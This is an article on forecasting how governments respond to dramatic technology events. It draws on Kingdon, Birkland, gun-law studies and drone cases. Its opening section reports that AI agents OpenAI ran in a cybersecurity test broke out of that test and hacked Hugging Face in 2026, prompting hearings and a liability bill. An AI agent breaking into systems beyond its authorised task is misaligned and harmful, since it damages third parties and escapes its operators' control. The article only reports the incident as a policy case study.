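# Forecasting how governments respond to visible AI demonstrations and incidents

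## What counts as a regulatory response to an event?

When an AI system startles the public, governments may make statements, hold hearings, write laws or do nothing. Forecasting these responses means estimating which will follow a given event, and how soon. This work draws on political science, where scholars have studied since at least the 1970s how disasters and scandals influence lawmakers, and on forecasting practice, which requires predictions that someone can later score.

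The months after a July 2026 breach show why scoring is hard. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 11 September, senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Four days later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 30 September, Hawley called for new AI rules at a Senate hearing, putting him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). By the next day, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had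 introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

The government had responded quickly if hearings count as a response, but it had not responded if only new legal duties count, because none of these steps had placed one on any AI company. Two forecasters who disagreed in July about whether the government would respond could both have claimed in October to be right.

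### Demonstrations and incidents

A salient event involves a technology and draws wide public and political attention within days. It may be a capability demonstration, meaning a release, announcement or test that shows a technology can do something new, whether or not anyone is harmed. It may also be an incident, in which the technology causes harm, nearly does so, or acts outside its permitted limits. The Hugging Face break-in was both, since the agents left the bounds of their test and showed what such agents can do. Forecasters who sort past events into these two groups need to decide in advance how to count cases that belong to both.

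An incident gives lawmakers a date, a victim and usually a company to summon. After a demonstration, officials must infer what a system might do later from what it can do now, and people can dispute that inference in good faith. Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger plain, though they disagree about whether governments heed such events.

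### The response stages

Several steps lie between an event and a penalty, and a government can stop at any of them.

| Response stage | What fixes its date | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or hearing | An official comments on the event, or a committee sits | No |
| Bill introduced | A legislator files a text | No |
| Executive action | A president, minister or regulator issues an order, rule or guidance | Sometimes |
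| Law enacted | The legislature passes the text and it receives any signature it needs | Not before it takes effect |
| Law in force | The law's duties begin to apply | Yes, if it carries penalties |
| Enforcement | An authority brings a case or imposes a penalty | Yes |

A binding rule is a law, regulation or order that someone can be penalised for breaking. Guidance and voluntary agreements are not binding rules, however much they change behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made the same distinction in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. They credited AI companies with progress on voluntary transparency, but objected that the companies decide how far such commitments go.

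Executive action varies more than any other stage, from an order telling an agency to write a report to a ban. A regulator can act at once if it has existing authority, meaning legal power it can use without a new law. Otherwise, it has to wait for the legislature.

Governments do not always take the steps in order, either. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened police and intelligence powers, more than a year before the government set up a commission of inquiry. Birkland (2019) notes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the Department of Homeland Security, founded in late 2002, opened only in 2003. Someone who records one date for "the response to September 11" has to choose among several that are up to two years apart.

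Forecasters learn very little from the introduction of a bill. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by mid-September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. A prediction of "a bill" would therefore have been correct whatever happened in July. Because the bills had different aims, forecasters should also specify whether they expect regulation to tighten or loosen. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. If it had, the United States could have enacted an AI law after an incident and ended up with fewer binding rules.

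A law may move policy in the expected direction without addressing the supposed cause of the event. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, commentators blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, and Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security. Birkland's explanation is that these were among the few things Congress could realistically legislate. A forecast that Congress would pass a law would have been scored as correct, and a forecast that it would restrict guns as wrong.

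Quantitative work on the US government gives another reason to specify the stage of the policy process. James True, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, in a paper in Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, review comparisons of how activity changes over time at different stages. Newspaper coverage, hearings and bill introductions change fairly smoothly, while laws and budgets stay almost flat for long stretches and then jump. True, Jones and Baumgartner attribute the difference to friction, since officials must notice a problem, agree on what it is and then satisfy rules that favour the status quo, such as supermajority requirements. Each stage adds friction, so a forecaster cannot infer the odds of a statute from the number of hearings.

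Suppose, for illustration, that hearings follow 80 of every 100 salient events, and that a new binding law follows 5 of them within two years. The forecast "the government will respond" then has a probability of 80 percent if "respond" means holding hearings, and 5 percent if it means passing a binding law within two years. To be usable, a forecast must include the government, the stage, the content and the deadline. An example is "Congress will enact a law by the end of 2027 that penalises developers for hacking by their agents."

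### Base rates, reference classes and lags

A base rate is how often an outcome has followed in comparable past cases. In the invented example, the base rate for a binding law is 5 in 100. The cases that a forecaster treats as comparable are called the reference class, and choosing them is usually harder than calculating the rate. The Hugging Face break-in could be grouped with earlier AI incidents, accidents with other technologies or cyberattacks, and these three classes may not give similar rates.

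Research on disasters can mislead forecasters about how often events lead to regulation. Birkland concedes that scholars tend to study fields prone to disaster, and so may partly choose their cases by the outcome. Famous disasters are often famous because a law followed. A reference class of such disasters will give too high a base rate, because it omits the forgotten events that got a week of headlines but no law.

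The lag is the time from a salient event to a named response stage. The lag from the break-in to the hearing on rogue agents was between two and three months. The lag to a law on agents' hacking was still unknown on 1 October, because the bill had only just reached the Senate. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, meaning that the response had not happened when data collection ended, so only a minimum lag is known. If a researcher excludes these cases and averages the rest, governments look faster than they are, because the slowest responses are the most likely to be missing.

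### Why events move governments

Most research on the question starts from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which grew out of interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his scheme in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Three largely independent "streams" run through government. They are problems that compete for attention, proposals that experts and advocates have worked out, and politics, which covers elections, interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally the three come together in a policy window, a short period in which a proposal that normally could not pass has a real chance. Some windows open on a known date, as after an election, and others open without warning. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who invest time and money in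 a favoured solution and try to attach it to the problem of the moment before the window closes.

On this view, an event by itself should produce only talk. Law should follow when a draft is ready and the politics are favourable, and it should resemble what its sponsors wanted before the event. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) recounts how later scholars divided the policy window in two. In the agenda window, policymakers connect a problem to a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal must survive vetoes, party numbers and bargaining. This division matches the gap between the early and late response stages, so a crowded hearing is evidence only about the agenda window.

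Kingdon's scheme has weaknesses as a forecasting tool. Its users have often defined and measured its terms inconsistently, a criticism that DeLeo and his co-authors take seriously, and an analyst can wait until a law has passed to declare that a window was open. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) tried to make the metaphor testable in *Multiple streams analysis*. Before a vote, a forecaster can check for signs that Signé draws from their work, including a technically workable proposal at an acceptable cost, a governing party that "owns" the issue and little organised opposition.

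Thomas Birkland developed one part of Kingdon's scheme, the focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his 1997 definition: an event that is sudden, relatively rare, harmful or suggestive of future harm, concentrated on a particular place or community, and known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. He called such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can know how much an event will focus attention until its effects appear, for which he allowed two years. He does think the course of the argument is predictable. Explanations and remedies multiply in the first days, and then the range narrows as people see which ideas are unlawful or cannot pass. Those who want change therefore hurry, while defenders of the existing rules can wait. Outcomes vary widely. In Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), the Exxon Valdez oil spill ends a fourteen-year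 deadlock in Congress, while the Three Mile Island nuclear accident has less concrete results.

AI incidents fit this definition fairly well, but capability demonstrations fit it badly. Birkland's later paper limits the term to events outside the control of the main players, whereas a company picks the date of its release and may brief officials beforehand. A new model's potential harm also does not usually fall on one place or community. The shorter definition in the encyclopedia entry *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* requires an event to be "sudden, rare, and harmful", which would exclude most demonstrations.

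Demonstrations may still influence policy gradually, as they accumulate. DeLeo, Taylor and their co-authors concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, since it built up over months and experts had expected something like it, but that it had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press. Indicators, meaning statistics that track a problem, can move an issue up the agenda almost as an accident does if they rise fast enough. The same review cites research in which accumulated experience opened policy windows and single events seldom did. Kingdon found that his transport experts brought up air safety only in 1979, after two dramatic air accidents in quick succession. Similarly, the signatories of the September letter to the Senate cited a summer's "wave" of incidents rather than a single break-in.

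*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts worry about a problem but the public does not. A dramatic event then alarms the public and makes people confident that the problem can be fixed. They slowly realise what a solution would cost and who benefits from things as they are. Interest declines, often because a newer issue has arrived, and finally the problem gets only occasional attention. A forecaster who accepts this should expect most of the action early and lower the odds of a law with each quiet month. But Downs added that agencies and programmes created at the peak almost always outlast the public's interest, so a short burst of attention can create a lasting regulator.

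Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Activity did not fall back to its old level afterwards. In a group of areas that included defence and welfare, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. These findings support Downs's account of the cycle's shape and lasting effects. However, the data are grouped by decade, so they can't show lags of months, and reorganising an agency is only a rough sign of changing the rules.

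It is less clear whether public attention steers Congress on AI in particular. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that social media attention to AI led lawmakers' attention to it, but only when people discussed its economic side. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such effect, even though lawmakers were growing more interested in ethics. An alarming event might therefore get heavy news coverage but have little effect on Congress, depending on what people think it is about.

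Baumgartner and Jones found that most policy areas change little for years while specialists and established interests control them, then shift sharply when outsiders start to see the issue differently and bring it before Congress or the president. Federal budgets follow this pattern, as annual changes in sixty categories of US spending from 1947 to 2003 include many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would produce. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to a sandpile, where steadily falling grains cause mostly small slides and occasionally a huge one. A shocking event can set off a large change, but so can a minor one when policy is already close to shifting.

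This means a forecaster's best single guess after nearly any event is "no major change", though the rare exception may go much further than a moderate forecast would predict. According to True, Jones and Baumgartner, forecasters can predict how often sharp changes happen overall, but not when they will happen or what their outcome will be.

### The rival explanation

All of this is compatible with the possibility that the law was coming anyway and the event only affected when it passed. Birkland supplies evidence for this. Many, perhaps most, of the Patriot Act's provisions had been on the wish list of the American right for years before the 2001 attacks. Baumgartner and Jones judged new civilian nuclear power to be dead for practical purposes by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people blame for the American industry's collapse. Birkland concludes that events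 can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new politics by themselves.

The two explanations imply different forecasts. If events only bring laws forward, an incident should raise the odds of a law within six months but barely change the odds within five years, and the forecaster's time is better spent on bills already close to passing. If events cause laws that would otherwise never have passed, both odds should rise. Checking whether the text existed before the event, how far it had got, and what happened in places or periods without such an event can help to tell the two explanations apart.

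A bill drafted before an event may have been about to pass anyway, or it may have been stuck, so the age of the draft doesn't show whether the event caused the law to pass. The oil spill law is hard to explain as one that would have passed anyway, because its supporters had failed to pass it for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The deadlock might still have ended eventually without the spill, and one case can't rule that out. Testing whether events cause laws to pass requires many dated events, including those after which nothing passed.

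## How often do shocking events change the law in other fields?

Mass shootings in the United States nearly provide such a test, because they have exact dates, strike some states and not others, and in many cases lead to no new law. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, used 169 of them to estimate how state legislatures respond. They collected 20,409 state gun bills and 3,199 state gun laws from the years up to 2014, and sorted the laws by whether they loosened or tightened the rules.

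### Mass shootings and state gun laws

An attack counted as a mass shooting if it killed at least four people and was unrelated to gangs, drugs, other crime or a family dispute. Luca and his co-authors compared each state's legislative output in the year after a shooting with its output in other years, controlling for national trends, economic conditions and the legislative calendar. The calendar matters because most state legislatures take up more new bills in the first year of a two-year term.

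The comparison measures the effect of shootings only if their timing is close to random. Luca and colleagues checked 32 characteristics of the states and found that only unemployment predicted shootings. Since legislators introduce fewer gun bills when unemployment is high, that link would tend to hide an effect rather than create a false one. Earlier gun bills and laws did not predict shootings. The researchers also randomly assigned imaginary shootings to years without real ones, 1,000 times, and found that the imaginary shootings had no effect.

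| Outcome in the year after a mass shooting | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced, all states | +15% | Yes |
| Gun bills introduced, Republican legislatures | +48% | Yes |
| Gun bills introduced, Democratic legislatures | +11% | No |
| Gun laws enacted, all states | +9% | No |
| Gun laws enacted, Republican legislatures | +32% | Yes |
| Gun laws enacted, Democratic legislatures | +7% | No |
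| Laws loosening gun rules, Republican legislatures | +115% | Yes |

Legislators clearly introduce more bills after a shooting, but the evidence that they pass more laws is weaker. That evidence is strongest for a change most outsiders would not have predicted, which is that Republican legislatures more than doubled the number of laws they passed to make guns easier to buy, own or carry. Florida, for example, allowed teachers to carry guns in school after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland.

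Luca and his co-authors found no significant rise in laws that tighten gun rules under either party, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise. When they looked only at shootings that killed ten or more people, they found a significant increase in these laws under both parties, but that result rests on 11 combinations of state and year.

They explain the party difference by arguing that parties act on issues where their voters trust them and are well organised. During the period of the study, gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights organisation. Supporters of gun rights were also more likely to write letters and give money. When a shooting raised the issue, the better organised gun-rights side used the opportunity.

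News coverage seems to matter too. An hour of gun-related coverage on the three main evening news programmes, in the ten days from the shooting, was associated with a 13 percent increase in bills. But shootings that kill more people also get more coverage, which makes it hard to separate the effect of coverage from that of deaths. Luca and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that it takes about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to produce as many bills as one death in a mass shooting, so the number of people harmed is a poor guide to how much lawmakers will do.

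Absolute numbers are more useful to a forecaster than percentages. Over 50 states and about 25 years, the totals average roughly 16 gun bills and 2.6 gun laws per state per year. A 15 percent rise in bills is therefore two or three extra bills, and a 9 percent rise in laws, if real, is about one extra law for every four states that have a shooting.

States pass gun laws so often that the forecast "this state will pass a gun law within a year" would usually be right after a shooting, so its success is almost worthless as evidence of how shootings affect the law. If laws arrived at random at the average rate, a state would pass at least one in about 92 percent of all years and about 94 percent of years that follow a shooting. States differ widely, so the true figures are lower, but the gap between them would still be small.

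The study measures responses only in the state where the shooting took place, so it misses any effect that a notorious attack has on the whole country at once. It also looks only one year ahead, so it misses effects that take longer. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* describes one such delayed effect. The 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut led campaigners to found the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety, which later helped to elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia. That legislature required background checks on all gun sales.

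By 2020 the balance had shifted, as states passed 42 laws that tightened gun rules and 14 that loosened them. According to the same article, the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, counted 179 new gun-control measures since Parkland. That count shows that legislatures have become more willing to tighten the rules, but not how much of the change Parkland caused, since nobody knows how many of the measures would have passed without it. It also suggests that the doubling of laws that loosen gun rules was specific to a period when one side was much better organised than the other.

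### Whether legislators change their votes

Legislatures might respond to a shooting because their members change their views on guns, or because members spend more time on guns without changing their views. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, tested the first possibility. They combined voting records with the Giffords Law Center's rankings, from permissive to restrictive, of every gun bill in the California legislature from 2011 to 2022. This gave each of 264 legislators a yearly score between -1 and 1. They then compared changes in the scores of legislators whose districts had suffered a mass shooting with changes in the scores of all other legislators.

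The scores of the affected legislators moved by 0.023 towards weaker gun control, with a standard error of 0.066. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -0.15 (weaker gun control) to about 0.11 (stronger), which rules out a large average shift but not a small one in either direction. When Chen and Kappelman added Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Missouri and Texas, for a total of 1,864 legislators and 28 shootings, they again found no average change. Nor did the affected legislators write or co-sponsor more gun bills. Some individual shootings seemed to change votes, though not all in the same direction.

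Chen and Kappelman interviewed five current and former members of the California legislature whose districts had suffered a shooting. Most said they had proposed or supported bills that they otherwise would not have, but the voting records do not show this. One Republican recalled the party warning that each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars at the next election, which may help explain why votes change so little. Forecasters should be cautious about politicians' stated plans in the weeks after an event and their later accounts of what they did.

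This study and the finding that shootings produce 15 percent more bills can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Chen and Kappelman compare affected legislators with their colleagues, so if a shooting made the whole legislature more active, the comparison would largely miss it. They also studied a later and more polarised period. And a legislature can pass more gun laws without any member changing sides, because party leaders decide which bills reach a vote. If that explains the difference, forecasters should look first at who controls the agenda after an event, and only then at whether legislators have changed sides.

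Shocking events do change some legislators' minds, but rarely enough of them to change the law. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 pupils and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Two Republicans in the state legislature later joined the Democrats in voting to advance a bill out of committee to raise the minimum age for buying a semi-automatic rifle from 18 to 21. The bill died soon afterwards.

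### Disasters and attention in Congress

Birkland studied national politics, focusing more on attention than on law. In *After Disaster*, he compared congressional hearings and testimony before and after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He modeled the change in attention using measures of news coverage, deaths and damage, the size of the area affected, the number of groups that join the debate, and the tone of witnesses' comments on existing policy. According to his summary in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, news coverage and damage are associated with more attention, but the internal politics of each field also substantially affect what happens after a disaster.

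Earthquakes seem to have changed US law more often than hurricanes have. Birkland (2005), in a set of lecture slides titled *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, matches a string of California laws to particular earthquakes but says he knows of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create a comparable programme for wind until 2004.

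Testimony at earthquake and hurricane hearings also differed. Witnesses at earthquake hearings talked mainly about relief for victims when they had a specific earthquake in mind, and otherwise about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses at hurricane hearings talked mainly about relief whether or not they had a specific hurricane in mind. Birkland attributes this to seismologists and engineers having formed a large professional community with its own proposals, which hurricane experts lacked.

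Birkland's model predicts attention, so it is of little use for estimating the odds that a statute will pass. His best-known case that ended in a statute is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills, and in particular over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months after the accident. Congress already had the main ideas for the law before the spill, and the spill made continued deadlock politically damaging.

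Other corporate disasters had less effect. Birkland rates how strongly interested groups mobilised as high after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, moderate after a food poisoning outbreak at the restaurant chain Jack in the Box, and low after the crash of a ValuJet airliner. Exxon also lost control of how the spill was explained, as rival accounts blamed an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference.

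The 17 months are a useful estimate of how long a stalled bill may take to become law after a shocking event, if most of the drafting is already done. The case doesn't show how often this happens. Congress has many stalled bills at any time, and a forecaster would need to know how many stayed stalled after a disaster that seemed to show the need for them.

As after Columbine, Congress's response to the September 2001 attacks did not always match what had gone wrong. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that the attacks exposed no major fault in American emergency management, since the response in New York and at the Pentagon was reasonably well organised. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security and took away its work on preparedness. In Birkland's view, this and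 the wider turn towards terrorism left the country less able to deal with natural disasters. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress passed another law that gave the agency its preparedness work back. A count of laws passed after such events would include both, though the second partly undid the first.

### Extreme weather and local policy

Leanne Giordono, Hilary Boudet and Alexander Gard-Murray first chose 15 extreme weather events that struck American communities between March 2012 and June 2017, then looked for any later change in local climate policy. The events included floods, wildfires, tornadoes, heat, winter storms and a landslide.

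Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, suits studies with too few cases for ordinary statistics. The researcher scores each case on a few conditions, such as whether many people died or how the community votes, and looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany the outcome. The method can identify a condition that is present wherever the outcome occurs, but it doesn't estimate probabilities.

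Every route to new forward-looking policy included a severe event, meaning one with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration, but severity alone was not enough. Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy* describes two combinations that led to change: a severe event with concentrated news coverage in a Democratic-leaning community, and a severe event in a Republican-leaning community that had recently been through other unusual weather. People in the Republican-leaning communities often avoided talking about climate change but prepared for the next disaster anyway.

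The changes were modest, such as levees, firebreaks and tornado shelters, and some communities changed nothing. No community in the 15 cases responded by trying to cut its carbon emissions. After a severe event, a forecaster who predicted that a town would adopt a measure to protect itself from the same hazard would have had a fair chance of being right, but a prediction that it would act on the hazard's cause would have been wrong every time.

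*Community adaptation efforts after extreme weather events*, an earlier comparison of 15 communities by Nilson, Boudet and Zanocco, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It found that such events had little effect on awareness of climate change or action on it, partly because people had other explanations for them. People blamed a landslide in Snohomish County, Washington, on unstable geology, logging and poor planning, and a wildfire in Yavapai County, Arizona, on natural cycles and neglected forests. Floods in Boulder, Colorado, did lead to some new policy, but Boulder was well-resourced and already took climate change seriously.

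Both samples are small, and neither includes communities that had no disaster, so they can't show how many of the measures would have been adopted anyway. Their strength is that they include communities that did nothing new after a disaster. In both samples, as with guns, the event mostly gave people a reason to do more of what they already favoured.

### The ordinary odds of a bill

A forecaster also needs to know how often bills pass when nothing shocking has happened. Congress numbers its bills and public laws in sequence, so the rate is easy to estimate. In the 2021–2022 Congress, members introduced a little over 15,000 bills and joint resolutions, and about 360 (roughly 2.4 percent) became law. In the next Congress, they introduced more than 16,000, and about 270 (roughly 1.7 percent) became law.

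The figure understates how many proposals become law, because congressional leaders often fold the text of smaller bills into a large one that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. But many of the bills that pass on their own do things like naming a post office. The share of bills that create a new binding rule for an industry is certainly well below one in fifty.

Totals collected by Luca and his co-authors imply that state legislatures enact about 16 percent of gun bills, some eight times the congressional rate. Extra bills are therefore much more likely to become law in a state than in Congress. Evidence from the states is a reasonable guide to what other states will do after an event, but a poor guide to what Congress will do.

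A typical bill in Congress has about a 2 percent chance of passing. An event that doubled that chance would have a very large effect, yet the bill would still have only a 4 percent chance. Committee approval, support from both parties and the backing of congressional leaders distinguish serious bills from typical ones, and statistical models of bill passage use these differences. But forecasts for a newly introduced bill should start at about 2 percent, regardless of the news.

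Forecasters can also overestimate the chance that at least one of many bills will pass. Suppose that members introduce 30 bills after an incident, each with a 2 percent chance of passing. If their fates were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 45 percent. The real chance is lower, possibly much lower, because many of the bills are near copies of one another, they compete for the same committee time, and the same leaders can block all of them.

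### Lists chosen by their outcome

Popular accounts of regulation often give the impression that disasters usually change the law. They list a shipwreck, a factory fire, a poisoned medicine and an oil spill, each with the law that followed, but omit the disasters that no law followed. Statisticians call this error "selection on the outcome".

Birkland's earthquake slides match sixteen laws, programmes and studies to eight earthquakes, from Long Beach in 1933 to Northridge in 1994. Each earthquake has at least one entry, so using the slides as a base rate would suggest that 100 percent of earthquakes lead to a law, programme or study. Birkland did not offer them as a base rate. He made them to explain why earthquakes changed policy more than hurricanes did.

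The same slides mention two earlier earthquakes that are not in the table. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, civic boosters mostly denied there was a problem. The Santa Barbara earthquake of 1925 led to more denial, but also to local recognition that building codes had to account for earthquakes. Including these two lowers the rate to eight in ten, and it would fall further if the count included damaging earthquakes that weren't relevant to the slides.

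The table also links laws to earthquakes loosely. It attributes the national earthquake law of 1977 to several earthquakes, including one in Alaska thirteen years earlier and one in China, and two California laws of 1986 to an earthquake in Mexico City. If the earthquake can be that long before the law or that far away, almost any earthquake law can be matched to one.

If a field had 100 salient events and a law followed 10 of them within two years, the rate would be only 10%.

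| Events that the compiler includes | Events | Followed by a law | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those remembered for the law that followed | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Also those that led to hearings but no law | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Also those that had a week of headlines and no hearing | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The number of laws is the same in every row, and only the denominator changes. Even 10 percent overstates the effect of events. If the same legislature passes a law in this field in 6 out of 100 two-year periods without a shocking event, then an event raises the chance by 4 percentage points, from 6 to 10 percent. A forecast of whether a law will pass should use the 10 percent, and an estimate of the event's effect should use the 4 points.

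A compiler can also make the opposite mistake and add hundreds of trivial events until the rate is close to zero. To avoid both mistakes, the compiler should decide which events count as salient before looking at what followed, using something measured at the time. For shootings, this could be the minutes of television coverage in the ten days from each one, which Luca and colleagues recorded for a different purpose. The compiler could then include every event above a minimum number of minutes and check whether a law had followed each one after the same number of months. This would give a rate that a forecaster could use.

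## What followed the best-known drone and gene-editing events?

Compiling such a list for drones or gene editing would be a large job, and the seven famous events below can't replace it. But their lags are exact, because governments date their orders, statutes and judgments to the day. Most of the cases also show how much of the response officials had prepared beforehand. Lags are in days from the event, or from the first public news of it.

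| Drone event | Response | Date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at the White House, 26 January 2015 | President calls for regulation | 27 January 2015 | 1 |
| | Registration rule published | 16 December 2015 | 324 |
| | Rule in force | 21 December 2015 | 329 |
| | Court strikes it down for hobbyists | 19 May 2017 | 844 |
| | Congress restores it | 12 December 2017 | 1,051 |
| Caracas attack, 4 August 2018 | US security secretary urges Congress to act | 5 August 2018 | 1 |
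| | House passes counter-drone powers | 26 September 2018 | 53 |
| | President signs them into law | 5 October 2018 | 62 |
| Gatwick closure, 19 December 2018 | Government announces a wider no-fly zone | 7 January 2019 | 19 |
| | Order made | 13 February 2019 | 56 |
| | Order in force | 13 March 2019 | 84 |
| | Act giving police new powers | 29 April 2021 | 862 |
| New Jersey sightings, from 18 November 2024 | House hearing | 10 December 2024 | 22 |
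| | Executive order | 6 June 2025 | 200 |
| | Law giving powers to state and local police | 18 December 2025 | 395 |
| | Interim rule carrying out the law | July 2026 | about 600 |

### The White House lawn and the drone register

Shortly after 3 a.m. on 26 January 2015, a two-foot quadcopter crashed on the White House grounds. Someone called the Secret Service later that morning to admit responsibility, and the agency thought the flight had been recreational (MPR News, *'Quad copter' flew into, crashed on White House grounds, Secret Service says*, 2015). By the next day, President Obama had called for drone regulation (Geier, *Obama calls for drone regulation after White House crash*, 2015).

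Four weeks after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, published a proposed rule for small drones. Congress had ordered the agency in 2012 to write such a rule, as Chief Judge Merrick Garland (2018) recounts in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, so it would be a mistake to attribute the proposal to the hobbyist's crash. The FAA did not publish the final rule until June 2016, 519 days after the crash.

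The drone register is more likely to have been a response, since the FAA announced it only in October 2015. Owners of drones weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds had to register, pay five dollars and mark the aircraft with a number. The FAA skipped the usual public comment period and gave its reasons in *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015). Reports of potentially unsafe flights had risen from 238 in all of 2014 to 1,133 in 2015 by early December. The agency also expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones that year, about half in the last quarter, and wanted the system running before the new owners started flying.

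The White House crash was only one of seven incidents that the officials gave as examples. In two others, drones kept firefighting aircraft away from California wildfires, and in another, debris from a falling drone injured an 11-month-old girl at an outdoor film screening in Pasadena. The crash probably helped to put drones on the agenda, but the officials justified the register with a rising count of incidents and a forecast of drone sales. A prediction in January 2015 that a binding rule would follow the crash within a year would have been correct, though the crash was probably not the reason for the rule.

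The register also depended on a disputed reading of the FAA's existing authority. Federal law had long required owners to register aircraft before flying them. The FAA argued that drones are aircraft and that it was ending its earlier choice not to enforce the requirement against hobbyists. John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist from the Washington area, sued, arguing that the 2012 act that ordered the rule for small drones also forbade the agency to make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft".

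Taylor won on 19 May 2017. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, Brett Kavanaugh (2017) wrote for the appeals court that "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler." He rejected the claim about leniency because the rule created a new system, with new fees, new duties and penalties of up to three years in prison, for people who had never had to deal with the FAA. The judgment did not affect registration of commercial drones, and Kavanaugh noted that Congress was free to change the law.

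Congress restored registration for hobby drones within 207 days of the court ruling against it, through a section of the annual defence act that President Trump signed on 12 December 2017 (Roberson, 2017, *New Drone Provisions Enacted Through National Defense Legislation*). The answer to "is there a binding registration rule for hobby drones?" was therefore yes at the end of 2015, no in the summer of 2017 and yes again by that Christmas. Measuring only the time until a rule is first published misses such reversals, so a careful forecasting question also has to say whether the rule must survive in court.

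### Caracas and a bill already before Congress

On 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives flew towards a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. He was unhurt, but the blasts injured several officers. The drones were standard aerial photography models that anyone could buy for about $5,000. In *The Necessary Authority to Counter Drone Threats*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2018) pointed out that federal officers in the United States could not lawfully have stopped such an attack. The law treats even a toy drone as an aircraft, so disabling one counted as interfering with an aircraft, and taking over its radio link could break wiretapping law.

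On 5 October, 62 days after the attack, President Trump signed a law that allowed the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to track, seize or destroy threatening drones around sensitive sites. It was the fastest new statute among the seven events here, and the dates alone make it look like a direct response to the attack.

The bill's history before the attack is evidence against that reading. GovInfo's *Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018* (2018) records its introduction in the Senate on 14 May, 82 days before the attack. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2019) held a hearing on it on 6 June, and the White House endorsed it on 17 July, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Legislation to Stop Threatening Drones in Their Tracks* (2018). A similar bill had been in the House since March. The proposal also had sponsors from both parties before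 the attack.

Congress also had to pass a bill that autumn to renew the FAA's authorisation, which was about to expire. Its leaders attached the counter-drone provisions to that bill, and the House approved the package on 26 September.

Kirstjen Nielsen, the secretary of homeland security, acted as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. She had argued for the counter-drone bill in a newspaper article a month before the drone attack in Venezuela. The day after the attack, she linked to that article and told Congress it was time to act, according to Unmanned Aerial's *DHS Calls for Action After Explosive Drone Incident in Venezuela* (2018). It is hard to judge how much this helped. When the House voted, the bill's sponsor, Congressman Michael McCaul, cited drug smuggling, surveillance of police and the Islamic State's drones. His office's statement, *House Passes Critical Countering Drone Legislation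 in FAA* (2018), does not mention Venezuela.

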